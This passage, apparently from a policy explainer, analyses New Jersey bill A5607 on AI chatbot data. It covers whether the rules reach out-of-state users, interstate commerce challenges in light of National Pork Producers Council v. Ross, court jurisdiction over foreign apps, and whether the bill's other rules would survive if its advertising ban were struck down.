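Neither the official statement nor the model bill's definition of a user limits the rules to people in one state. Read literally, the bill could require an app company in Texas to delete an Ohio user's chats after two years. The sponsors probably did not intend this. EPIC describes the bill as helping "New Jerseyans" who suffer harm, and the model bill lets officials seek damages on behalf of the state's residents. Courts generally presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders.

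Even with that presumption, a court could decide that the bill protects a Trenton resident who uses a chatbot on a business trip to Philadelphia, a tourist who uses one in Atlantic City, or both. New York avoided this dispute by covering only users who are physically in the state. New Jersey could do the same, though providers would then need to know roughly where their users are.

Out-of-state companies could argue that the bill interferes with interstate commerce. According to Seewald, Jack Ramirez of the New Jersey Business and Industry Association told legislators considering other AI bills that state-specific rules create problems for products that cross state lines. He warned that companies might stop offering some products in New Jersey. Barnes told Giella that companies will instead build to the strictest state's standard "rather than run fifty versions," in which case a New Jersey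 law would change chatbots across the country.

A state law is not unconstitutional merely because it affects businesses in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farms that had to change were in other states. A5607 would treat New Jersey and out-of-state companies alike, which also makes it easier to defend. In the California privacy case, the trial judge found that NetChoice was unlikely to win its interstate commerce claim, partly because the parties had argued it only briefly.

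New Jersey has the stronger case if its rules apply only to chats with people in the state. A company can offer a separate download button or deletion schedule there, even if that is expensive. A Texas company would have the stronger case if New Jersey tried to penalize it for a chat with an Ohio resident in Ohio. A small foreign app with no subscribers or advertising in New Jersey could also argue that the state's courts have no authority over it.

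### What would happen to the rest of the bill?

If a court struck down the advertising ban, it would have to decide whether the other rules could continue without it. The model bill includes a severability clause, an instruction to courts to preserve the remaining provisions. California's children's privacy law had no such clause, and litigants have spent years disputing which parts can stand alone. The official statement does not mention severability, so the sponsors should make sure that A5607 kept the clause. The limits on selling and keeping chats would work without the monthly assessment, so a court could easily separate the two.
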